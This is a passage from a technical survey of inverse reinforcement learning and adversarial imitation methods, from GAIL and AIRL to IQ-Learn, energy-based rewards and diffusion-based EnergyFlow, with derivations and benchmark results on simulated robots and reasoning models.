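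rePIRL used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions as demonstrations, with four for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 programming problems. It trained small models with three and four billion parameters. The four-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.4 per cent when trained only on whether its final answers were right and 25.7 per cent when trained to copy Claude's solutions. The corresponding programming averages were 39.8, 35.5 and 31.5 per cent. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token, rePIRL's lead in mathematics over training on final answers shrank to 1.2 percentage points.

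In these experiments, the model also received a reward for correct final answers, and the learned reward had only 5 to 10 per cent of that reward's weight. Wu and colleagues also moved the model's own correct solutions into the set of demonstrations and kept only its failures as samples, so the weighted sum no longer estimates Z over all texts. Without this change, the three-billion-parameter model's average in mathematics fell from 33.5 to 31.7 per cent, the same as with final-answer training alone. Importance weights still worked better than giving the sampler more training between reward updates.

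Wu and colleagues also ran the test in which the pouring cost had scored 34 per cent. They froze the reward and used it to train a fresh copy of the four-billion-parameter model on different mathematics problems, without any information about correct answers. The new model improved substantially and did about as well as one trained on correct answers. Training required an extra penalty for badly formatted answers to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

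This result is better than the one from the almond experiment, but the test was easier. The fresh copy started from the same pretrained model as the original sampler, so its first attempts probably resembled texts the reward model had already seen. A robot controller that starts from scratch for a new cup position has no such shared starting point.

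## 2016–2018: adversarial training, from whole trajectories to single steps

Guided cost learning alternates between training a sampler and adjusting a cost to separate the sampler's runs from the demonstrations. Researchers were already generating images with a similar procedure, the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014. In their second 2016 paper, Finn and colleagues proved that one change to the GAN makes the two procedures the same.

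### Generators and discriminators

A GAN consists of two networks with opposite aims. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. The discriminator receives an equal mixture of real and generated samples and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to minimise

L = E[−log D(x)] over real samples + E[−log(1 − D(x))] over generated samples

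and adjusts the generator to raise D(x) for the generated samples. If real samples have density p and generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A kind of image that is three times as common among the real samples as among the generated ones gets a score of 0.75. Once the generator matches the data, D is ½ everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance.

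In control, the demonstrations are the real samples, the policy is the generator, and its practice runs are the generated samples. An image generator usually cannot report the density of its own output, so an ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio from examples. A policy does give the probability of each action it takes. Finn and colleagues therefore insert the known q into the formula and replace p with the maximum-entropy model:

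D(τ) = (1/Z) exp(−c(τ)) / [(1/Z) exp(−c(τ)) + q(τ)]

Training adjusts the cost c and the number Z. If the dynamics are random, their probabilities multiply both terms and cancel.

The log-odds of this discriminator, log D − log(1 − D), are −c(τ) − log q(τ) − log Z, so it is an ordinary logistic classifier with −log Z as the adjustable constant. It is optimal when exp(−c)/Z equals the density of the demonstrations, regardless of the policy. In a standard GAN, the optimal discriminator changes with the generator, and Finn and colleagues suggest that removing this dependence may make training much more stable.

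### The equivalence proof

The proof has three parts, which deal with Z, the gradient of the cost and the loss of the policy. For the first, set the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero. This gives

Z = E[exp(−c(τ)) / μ(τ)], where μ(τ) = ½ (1/Z) exp(−c(τ)) + ½ q(τ)

and the average is over the equal mixture of demonstrations and practice runs. This is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, with the mixture as its proposal. Guided cost learning used a similar mixture but estimated the density of the demonstrations with a Gaussian, whereas μ uses the current model.

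Equivalently, D averages ½ over the mixture, since half of the trajectories are demonstrations. In the two-move gripper example, the partition function Z was 13.83. Assume that the demonstrator follows that model and the policy picks each of the four trajectories with probability ¼. If the learner has the right rewards but starts with Z = 5, the discriminator gives the mixture an average score of 0.71. Training fits Z as a constant of the classifier, raising it until the average score falls to ½, which happens at the correct value of 13.83.

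For the second part, differentiate the same loss with respect to the parameters of the cost. At the fitted Z,

∇L = E[∇c(τ)] over demonstrations − E[(1/Z) exp(−c(τ)) / μ(τ) × ∇c(τ)] over the mixture

This is exactly the importance-sampled gradient of the maximum-entropy likelihood, provided that the learner treats the weights as fixed numbers when it differentiates. Because the weight in the second term equals 2D(τ), the gradient can also be written as

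∇L = E[(1 − D) ∇c] over demonstrations − E[D ∇c] over practice runs

A step against this gradient lowers the cost of demonstrations to which the classifier assigns a low D and raises the cost of practice runs to which it assigns a high D. A run clearly unlike a demonstration has D near zero and so has little effect on the step, just as the run that ended 4 cm from the slot had only 7 per cent of the weight.

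The third part concerns the policy. GAN researchers had used two losses for the generator, log(1 − D) and −log D, and Finn and colleagues add them together:

E[log(1 − D) − log D] = E[c(τ)] + E[log q(τ)] + log Z, with τ drawn from q

The right-hand side is the cost minus the entropy plus a constant, so the policy minimises the same objective as the sampler in guided cost learning.

Someone who knows q could also skip the discriminator and fit the policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which is behaviour cloning. Finn and colleagues explain why this can give worse results when the policy is too simple for the data. Suppose demonstrators use two slots of a dish rack equally, but the policy can produce only one cluster of motions. Maximum likelihood spreads the cluster over both slots, with its centre on the bar between them. A flexible cost can represent both slots, and a policy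 that minimises it will do better by settling on one. The robot then puts the plate in a slot, although it reproduces only half of the demonstrated behaviour.

The paper contains no experiments. By the time it appeared, another group had already trained adversarial imitators on large simulated bodies.

### Matching state-action frequencies

Most researchers judged a learned cost function by the policy it produced, so Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why they should learn the cost function at all. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, they set out to learn the policy directly, with a method they called GAIL.

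Their argument uses the state-action frequencies of a policy,

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

which count how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Every policy has its own set of frequencies, and no two policies share one. Ho and Ermon proved that if a learner runs maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the cost, and then solves the forward problem for that cost, the final policy has exactly the demonstrator's frequencies. The costs serve only as multipliers that enforce the match, as the weights θ did for the feature averages in 2008. It is as though every state-action pair had a feature of its own.

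Exact matching is useless for a robot arm because a finite set of demonstrations contains almost none of the possible real-valued states, so the required frequency would be zero nearly everywhere. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise the mismatch instead of forbidding it, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each of the two distributions to their average. Up to a constant, this equals the best score a classifier can achieve in distinguishing samples from the two distributions, so it can be estimated by a discriminator D(s, a) that takes single state-action pairs as input.

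Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. run the current policy in the simulator;
2. adjust the discriminator slightly to separate these state-action pairs from the demonstrator's;
3. improve the policy by one limited step, using −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward.

The limit in step 3 comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that bounds the divergence between the old and new policies. Unlike guided cost learning, GAIL needs no model of the dynamics.

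Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. The demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table compares GAIL with behaviour cloning on four of the tasks, at the smallest and largest numbers of demonstrations.

| Task (demonstrator's score) | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4,463) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 |
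| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Ant (4,228) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid (9,575) | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (−4.1) | 4 | −11.0 | −32.4 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −5.7 |

On the simulated humanoid, which has 376 state variables and 17 action variables, GAIL matched its demonstrator with the smallest dataset. Behaviour cloning was also erratic. On Walker, a two-legged body, it scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,599 with 25. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL only on Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target. This was true even after Ho and Ermon added the small entropy bonus that gave the GAIL scores in the table.

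"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" also compared GAIL with two older methods whose cost functions were weighted sums of fixed features. These simple costs were enough to match or nearly match the demonstrator on the one-legged Hopper, but on the ant both methods scored worse than random actions.

GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed but requires a lot of practice. The humanoid runs used 75 million simulated steps, which would take a robot acting 20 times a second about 43 days nonstop. The PR2, by contrast, learned to place plates in seven and a half minutes of motion. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL needed about as much practice as training with the true reward, and they suggest starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning to reduce the amount needed.

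### Why GAIL's discriminator is not a reward

The discriminator in GAIL compares the demonstrator with the current policy, so its output depends on both. Suppose the demonstrator puts 80 per cent of plates in the left slot of a rack and the rest in the right. With an ideal discriminator, the rewards for the two slots change as the learner's habits change:

| Learner's use of the left slot | Reward for left | Reward for right |
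|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 1.61 |

The reward for the right slot increases almost fivefold from the first row to the last, although the demonstrator's preferences have not changed. These shifts push the learner towards 80 per cent. Once it reaches 80 per cent, the discriminator outputs ½ for every state and action, so every action receives a reward of log 2, or 0.69. Training a new policy on this final reward would not teach it to prefer one slot to the other, or to pick up a plate.

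Finn and colleagues explain that GAIL's cost remains implicit in the discriminator because the discriminator's formula does not include the policy's density. GAIL therefore discards the discriminator after training and keeps the policy. This is enough for its stated aim of imitation, but a robot with a damaged leg would have no learned cost function with which to retrain.

### From trajectories to single steps

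The discriminator of Finn and colleagues contains a cost function that could be kept after the policy is discarded. Fu and colleagues were the first to implement this discriminator, and it trained badly. They attribute this to the high variance of judging whole trajectories. The log-odds include log q(τ), a sum over every time step. For a five-second motion of the PR2 arm, an error of only 0.1 per step in the same direction adds up to 10 over 100 steps, which changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000. The classifier then assigns every run a probability close to 0 or 1, which gives little information about which runs are slightly better. Fifty demonstrations also give it only fifty positive examples, whereas a classifier of single steps would have 5,000.

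Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), applies the same idea to one step at a time:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)]

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Summed over a run, this is the total of f plus an entropy bonus, so the policy again solves the maximum-entropy forward problem with f as its reward.

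Z has disappeared from the formula. At the optimum the policy equals the demonstrator's and D is ½, so exp f must equal the demonstrator's action probability:

f(s, a) = log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This is the soft advantage. In the gripper example, the model moves left first with probability 61 per cent and then left again with probability 88 per cent. The logarithms, −0.50 and −0.13, add up to −0.63, which equals the trajectory's reward minus log Z (2 − 2.63). The soft values of the states thus normalize the probabilities at each step, as Z does for whole trajectories.

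The justification for the per-step discriminator is weaker than the one for whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues show that its gradient equals the maximum-entropy gradient when the policy is optimal for the current f. During training, the policy is only approximately optimal.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

The soft advantage is a valid reward, but it is only the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. It scores each action by how likely the demonstrator was to take it under the original dynamics. A robot that optimises it after losing the use of a leg will try to move as it did before. To get something more durable, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

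f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. They can account for the part of the advantage that comes from expected later rewards, which leaves g to represent the reward itself. After training, the learner keeps g and discards h.

Fu and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the soft value function plus a constant. The theorem requires that

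- the true reward depends only on the state;
- the dynamics are deterministic;
- the dynamics satisfy a condition called decomposability.

The first condition excludes any penalty on large torques, though most robot engineers would want one. The second matters because f is computed from one actual next state s′, so with random dynamics, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) is only a noisy sample of the advantage.

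Decomposability requires every pair of states to be linked. Two states are linked if the robot can reach both from some third state in a single step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Without these links, the learner cannot tell a reward in the current state from a value in the next one. Suppose a robot must switch between holding a plate and being empty-handed at every step. Adding 1 to the reward for holding and subtracting 1 for being empty-handed does not change its best behaviour, so demonstrations cannot rule out this change. If an engineer later lets the robot wait, it can collect the extra point at every step by never putting the plate down. The learner could have ruled out this reward if the robot had been able to wait during the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues note that allowing the robot to stay where it is can satisfy the condition.

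They also prove a converse, that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. In their counterexample, one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one. A reward of +1 for the first action and −1 for the second produces the right behaviour, but if the actions' effects are swapped, the same reward leads the robot to the bad state every time.

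### How well the learned rewards worked

Fu and colleagues first compared how well the methods imitated demonstrators, using 50 demonstrations per task and leaving the environment unchanged. Their demonstrators differ from Ho and Ermon's, so these scores can be compared only with each other.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
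| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, reward from state and action | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, reward from state only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

Switching from whole trajectories to single steps turned failure into success on HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, a simulated snake-like body, the whole-trajectory version did hardly better than random actions, which scored −11.5. AIRL performed about as well as GAIL, which is evidence against Ho and Ermon's suggestion that learning a cost first is wastefully indirect.

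However, restricting the reward to the state halved the HalfCheetah score, possibly because such a reward cannot penalize effort.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state helps when the environment changes. In one test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going around a wall on the left. Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that the only way through was on the right. New policies consistently reached the goal only when they were trained on rewards from the state-only version of AIRL. Rewards that also depended on the action favoured the old route, now blocked, and the policy learned by GAIL also took that route.

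The reward that taught the ant with two disabled legs to crawl also came from state-only AIRL. The whole-trajectory version scored −43.4 on that test with a state-only reward and −44.8 without that restriction. Its failure is weak evidence about whether a reward learned from whole trajectories can transfer, because that version had not learned to make the intact ant run either.

The crawling ant's score of 130.3 is evidence of transfer, since its gait appears in none of the demonstrations. But it is less than half of the 315.5 achieved with the true reward, and the test was favourable because g was a linear function of its inputs in the continuous-control experiments, while h was a neural network. A crawling ant passes through many states that the demonstrator never visited, and a linear reward for forward speed still rewards forward speed there. A flexible network may not generalise to such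 states, as the almond-pouring cost illustrated.

AIRL's rewards, like the costs from guided cost learning, tend to explain behaviour only near the current policy. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by training the discriminator on runs from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

### Overconfident discriminators

Adversarial imitation remained difficult to train. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), has no upper limit as the discriminator's output D approaches 1. The reward is 0.69 at D = 0.5, 2.3 at D = 0.9 and 9.2 at D = 0.9999, where a further increase of less than 0.0001 in D can raise it without bound. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that a discriminator that becomes overconfident early in training may give a poor action a score near 1, so the reward jumps and the policy makes a large update in the wrong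 direction. They report a proof that the gradients can explode in this way when the policy is deterministic.

CREDO, the remedy that accompanied the proof, caps the reward at a fixed maximum. D2-Imitation, another method in the survey, drops adversarial training and trains the discriminator only once, on demonstrations and random behaviour. New experience that the discriminator scores above a threshold earns a reward of 1, and the rest earns 0. This is more stable but gives the policy coarser guidance. Both methods aim to produce a good policy rather than recover the demonstrator's reward.

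Other researchers changed the discriminator, for example by building it from a diffusion model. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) instead studied how the discriminator's output becomes a reward. The log-odds from a well-trained discriminator estimate ℓ, the logarithm of the ratio of how often the demonstrator makes a given state-action choice to how often the learner does. Every adversarial method then applies some function to ℓ to get the reward, and the table gives the reward from four of these functions.

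| Method | Function | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 5.01 |
| AIRL | ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| FAIRL | −ℓe^ℓ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 | −742 |
| DAIL | ½ σ(ℓ)(tanh ℓ + 1) | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

FAIRL is a variant that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from AIRL. Its huge penalties probably explain why it did badly in these experiments. The sign of the reward can also affect how long runs last. If most rewards are negative, as they often are with AIRL, a policy can improve its total by ending the run early. Always-positive rewards like GAIL's instead favour longer runs.

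Chirra and colleagues found the last function, which they named discovered adversarial imitation learning (DAIL), with help from a language model. Starting from established functions, GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly combined pairs of them into new ones, written as code. The researchers trained a policy with each candidate on a simplified version of Space Invaders and kept the candidates whose policies behaved most like the demonstrations. DAIL was the best of 200 candidates after a three-hour search.

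DAIL's rewards always lie between 0 and 1, so an overconfident discriminator cannot make them spike. DAIL also gives almost no reward for poor behaviour. Chirra and colleagues found that ℓ was around −2 for nearly random actions. At that value, GAIL's reward is still 18 per cent of its reward for a perfect match, while DAIL's is less than 1 per cent.

On the game used for the search, DAIL's returns were 12.5 per cent better than GAIL's. DAIL's reward function also worked on tasks not used in the search, including simulated bodies such as the ant and HalfCheetah, where it had the highest average score, although AIRL's median was slightly higher. On three simplified Atari games, DAIL beat GAIL under three of five ways of stabilising the discriminator. The gap was largest with spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator can respond to its input. There, DAIL scored 0.80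 and GAIL 0.32, on a scale where 1 is the demonstrator's score. Without stabilisation, GAIL was ahead by 0.85 to 0.80. The shape of the reward function clearly affects performance, but it does not replace the other safeguards.

DAIL learns to imitate the demonstrator but does not recover a useful reward. When the learner matches the demonstrator, ℓ is zero and every action earns 0.25, so the final reward, like GAIL's, does not distinguish between actions. The reward function also corresponds to no known divergence, so training is not guaranteed to converge to a match.

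### A discriminator beside a hand-written reward

Robot engineers often use a discriminator to reward the style of movement and write the task reward by hand. Adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method from 2021, adds the two rewards together, with the discriminator rewarding the policy for moving like reference motions. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to help a humanoid robot recover from being pushed. Its discriminator uses the forces under the feet, contact timing, centre-of-mass motion and the body's angular momentum, instead of the joint positions and velocities used in AMP.

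Their discriminator outputs a score instead of a probability. Training pulls the score towards +1 for reference motions and −1 for the robot's own, and penalises steep changes in the score near the reference motions. The policy's reward is

max(0, 1 − ¼(score − 1)²)

multiplied by a constant. It is highest at a score of 1 and can never be negative, so this design too prevents spikes.

Lee and colleagues tested their policy in simulation with sudden pushes that changed the robot's velocity by 3 metres per second. The robot stayed upright in 91.4 per cent of trials, compared with 73.4 per cent for AMP and 5.5 per cent for a policy trained on the task reward alone. They also trained a policy without a discriminator, rewarding the robot directly for keeping the same physical quantities close to their reference averages. It stayed upright in 14.1 per cent of trials, which is good evidence for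 the adversarial part of the method. The comparison with AMP is less conclusive, because both methods took their reference motions from a simplified physical model, and AMP might do better with high-quality recordings of people.

The same experiments bear on the choice between whole trajectories and single steps. Lee and colleagues gave the discriminator short windows of consecutive steps and varied their length:

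| Steps in the window | Stayed upright |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 49.2% |
| 8 | 91.4% |
| 16 | 33.6% |

A single step cannot show whether a foot is about to land. Lee and colleagues suggest that a long window lets the discriminator pick up timing differences between the simplified model and the real body, which have nothing to do with good balance. But the drop from 8 to 16 steps is steep, and they kept the other settings fixed, so part of the drop may come from settings that were not tuned for the longer window.

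An optimiser, not a person, produced the reference motions here, and the discriminator scores only whether a movement resembles them. The hand-written reward still has to specify where the robot should go, so an engineer who wants the robot to do something else must write a new reward.

### Training new agents on the learned reward

In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) aim to produce a reward that other agents can use. They start from the version of AIRL whose reward depends on state and action, and add a behaviour-cloning term to the policy's loss. This speeds up learning, but the policy soon acts so much like the demonstrator that the discriminator gets hardly any examples of bad actions, and so learns little about what makes them bad.

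Silue and colleagues supply the missing mistakes by adding random noise to the policy's actions before passing them to the discriminator. Each batch ranges from heavily disturbed actions to nearly unchanged ones. The noisy actions partly replace the early, poor runs that guided cost learning kept in its sample set.

They tested the finished reward by training new agents on it, the same test that exposed the almond-pouring cost. On six standard simulated tasks, agents trained on the Hybrid-AIRL reward did at least as well as those trained on the AIRL reward. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. AIRL's reward favoured pushing right almost everywhere, so new agents never learned to build up momentum. The Hybrid-AIRL reward favoured each direction in the appropriate states, and new agents reached the goal.

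The difference was largest in two-player limit poker, where the demonstrations came from records of online games. Silue and colleagues trained agents on each learned reward and had them play against an agent trained on the money won or lost. The Hybrid-AIRL agent won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand, and the AIRL agent lost 693. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. The opponent was a software library's default agent and not a strong player, but the contest tests the reward and not just the policy that helped to train it.

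These results are limited as evidence about learning from people for two reasons. First, the discriminator can also train on the true rewards of the demonstrated actions, and a moderate amount of this helped in MountainCar. An engineer who has those rewards has less need for IRL, though the poker agents did not use them. Second, Silue and colleagues found that the amount of cloning that produces the best policy may differ from the amount that produces the best reward, so good imitation is not a reliable sign of a good reward.

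The new agents trained under the same rules or physics as the original policy. Hybrid-AIRL does not separate the reward from the shaping, and Silue and colleagues state that it is not guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics. Its reward is therefore less broadly reusable than the state-only reward of Fu and colleagues. It can train a new agent in the same environment, but nobody has tested whether it could train an ant to crawl after losing two legs.

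## 2021–2026: learning rewards without estimating the partition function

Adversarial methods train a reward and a policy against each other, so each has to adapt as the other changes. More recent methods try to avoid this. Some learn a soft Q-function and calculate the reward from it. Others learn the score, which is the gradient of an action's log-probability and doesn't depend on the partition function. Neither approach requires integrating over trajectories, though they sometimes still require integrating over actions.

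### Reading the reward from a soft Q-function

With discounting, the soft Q-function satisfies Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da. Earlier methods choose a reward and then solve for Q, which is the forward problem. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, choose Q and get the reward by subtraction:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

In the two-move gripper example, which has no discounting, the soft Q-values at the start are 2.13 for left and 1.69 for right. The states that follow have soft values of 2.13 and 0.69. Subtracting these from the Q-values gives 0 for left and 1 for right, the true rewards for the first move.

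When every run starts in the same state, a learner can compute Z from Q by integrating over only the first action, which means integrating over seven torques instead of 700.

The learner then solves

maximise E[φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] over demonstrations − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

where φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) penalises large rewards. Garg and colleagues prove that this objective has no false peaks when states and actions are finite and Q can be any function. A neural network does not have this guarantee.

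The penalty keeps the rewards small and selects one of the many that fit the behaviour equally well. Because it involves the next state, it also makes the objective depend on the dynamics. Without the penalty, φ(x) = x and the soft values cancel along each demonstration, leaving the average of Q(s, a) − V(s). This is the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, so the learner would be doing behaviour cloning.

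In continuous control, the learner still has to integrate exp Q over the actions to get V(s). Garg and colleagues avoid the exact integral by training an explicit policy π with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that includes an entropy bonus. They replace V(s) with

V^π(s) = E[Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)], with a drawn from π

This estimate is too low by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to the ideal policy, whose density is proportional to exp Q. Guided cost learning also had to keep a sampler close to its target, but its target was a distribution over whole trajectories. The continuous version of IQ-Learn still alternates between training two networks, and the policy is trained to minimize the same objective that Q is trained to maximize. It is therefore closer to adversarial training than the discrete version, which trains only Q.

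Garg and colleagues gave each method one demonstration per task:

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

These scores measure imitation. Garg and colleagues also report that the learned reward has a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward on Hopper. That is strong agreement on one task, but it does not show that a new policy could be trained on the reward. They also acknowledge that the reward depends on the dynamics, so it may not work if the robot changes.

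### The score of a policy

In the maximum-entropy model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − log Z(s). The partition function of a single state, Z(s), does not depend on which action the robot takes, so its gradient with respect to the action is zero:

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a)

For a one-dimensional Gaussian policy with mean m and variance v,

log π(a | s) = −(a − m)²/(2v) − ½ log(2πv)

The last term is the normalising constant. Differentiating removes it and leaves a score of −(a − m)/v. When the cart from the linear-quadratic example is 2 units from its target, m = −1 and v = ¼, so the score is −4(a + 1). At a = 0 the score is −4, so the log-probability rises as a becomes negative. At a = −1 the score is zero.

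Demonstrations contain actions but not their scores. Denoising score matching, which Pascal Vincent introduced in 2011, estimates the scores by adding random noise σε to each recorded action, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution, and training a network to predict −ε/σ from the noisy action. Different combinations of action and noise can produce the same noisy action, so the best prediction is the average of −ε/σ over those combinations, weighted by their probability. This average equals the score of the noisy distribution. For the cart, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 doubles the variance to ½ and gives a score of −2(a + 1). With a standard deviation of 0.01, the score is −3.998(a + 1), almost the true score.

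Each training step is an ordinary regression on one noisy action, however many dimensions the action has. With little noise, though, the network learns about only a thin region around the demonstrations, while a lot of noise blurs the details.

### Fixed rewards from the demonstrator's energy

The score is a gradient, so the learner has to convert it to a single number before using it as a reward. Energy-based models do this by training a network to output an energy, E, whose negative gradient, −∇E, matches the score. Lower energy then means higher probability.

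Liu, He and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, a method they call EBIL, treat each demonstrated state and action as one vector x. They add noise to get y and minimise

‖x − y + σ²∇E(y)‖²

They then freeze the network and train a policy with −E as its reward, up to a linear rescaling. The reward does not change as the policy trains, so the two cannot destabilise each other.

Liu and colleagues' energy describes how often the demonstrator visits a state and takes an action there. Up to a constant, −E is log π(a | s) + log ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the frequency of the state. The energy can therefore be used to compare states, but it favours common states over valuable ones. A robot could earn more reward by hovering where the demonstrator moved slowly than by finishing the task. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a point to follow a path using only state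 frequencies. The point moved back and forth near the start until they added a reward for exploring along the path's main direction.

With four demonstrations from mediocre demonstrators, EBIL scored 2,335 on the two-legged Walker2d and GAIL scored 329. With better demonstrators, GAIL scored higher, at 4,093 to EBIL's 3,027. This reversal may be partly because Liu and colleagues scored the final policy in the first comparison but the best saved version in the second, so deterioration late in training lowered scores only in the first. They also found that policies sometimes learned better from a half-trained energy network than from a fully trained one, whose reward was nearly flat away from the demonstrations.

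In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) address this flatness by training one energy network on many noise levels. The network scores pairs of consecutive states, so the demonstrations need no recorded actions and can come from motion capture. The policy starts with the energy for the largest noise level, which provides guidance even when the policy's motions are clumsy. When the policy's average energy has improved by a set fraction, the algorithm switches to the next smaller noise level, and it switches back if the average worsens by the same fraction.

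In simulated humanoid tasks, including walking and martial arts, NEAR performed comparably to adversarial motion priors on several measures. It is less clear how much the switching contributes. Diwan and colleagues compute the energy at each noise level by dividing one network's output by σ, so switching levels changes the size of the raw energy but not the ranking of motions.

### Diffusion models as discriminators

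Denoising score matching is also how researchers train diffusion models, and some have put these models inside an adversarial method. Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, adapt one such method, diffusion-reward adversarial imitation learning (DRAIL), to legged robots. A single network predicts the noise added to a motion, once with the label "demonstration" and once with the label "policy". The discriminator is

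D = σ(error with the policy label − error with the demonstration label)

where σ is the logistic function. If the errors are 0.9 and 0.2, D is 0.67 and GAIL's reward formula, −log(1 − D), gives 1.10.

Stępień and colleagues judged by eye that this discriminator produced better motions than a standard one, and ran the resulting policies on a four-legged robot. But the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest behaviour, so DRAIL's final reward is no more reusable than GAIL's.

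### EnergyFlow

A diffusion policy is a robot policy that learns the score of the demonstrator's actions in each state. It starts from random noise and follows the score until it reaches a plausible action. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, observe that, under the maximum-entropy model, this score is also the gradient of the soft Q-function, up to a constant factor. Their method, EnergyFlow, trains one energy network E(a, s, t) to serve as both policy and reward. Each training step

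1. draws a demonstrated state s and action a;
2. picks a random t between 0 and 1, which sets the noise σ(t) between 0.01 and 10;
3. forms the noisy action aₜ = a + σ(t)ε;
4. differentiates the energy with respect to aₜ;
5. adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = E[σ(t)² ‖−∇E(aₜ, s, t) + ε/σ(t)‖²]

The factor σ(t)² gives all noise levels similar weight. To choose an action, the robot starts with noise of standard deviation 10 and takes 20 steps of

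a ← a − Δt × ½ (dσ²/dt) ∇E(a, s, t)

while t falls from 1 to 0.001. The network generates 16 actions at a time. For a robot whose actions have eight numbers, that is a distribution over 128 numbers, and neither training nor action selection computes its normalising constant.

Ordinary diffusion policies output the score directly as a vector, and that vector field may not be the gradient of any function. Integrating it to compare actions could then rank action A above B, B above C and C above A. Obtaining the score by differentiating a single energy prevents this, but training then has to differentiate the network twice.

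Ji and colleagues also argue that this restriction helps the policy generalise. Their bound on the complexity of unrestricted fields grows with the square root of the number of action dimensions, while their bound for energy-based fields depends on a smoothness measure, L. However, L sums the network's sensitivity to every action dimension, so it can grow at the same rate. The experiments are better evidence, because EnergyFlow succeeded more often than diffusion and flow policies when objects were moved medium or large distances from their usual starting positions.

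### Success at imitation

Ji and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated manipulation tasks from RoboMimic and five from Meta-World. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | RoboMimic | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyFlow | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Diffusion Policy | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| IQ-Learn | 69.8% | 68.9% |
| NEAR | 66.5% | 63.6% |
| EBIL | 61.7% | 60.9% |

The comparison with Diffusion Policy is the most informative because both methods used the same network apart from its output. EnergyFlow's lead on RoboMimic was largest on the hardest task, in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it. EnergyFlow succeeded in 84.2 per cent of attempts and Diffusion Policy in 77.2 per cent.

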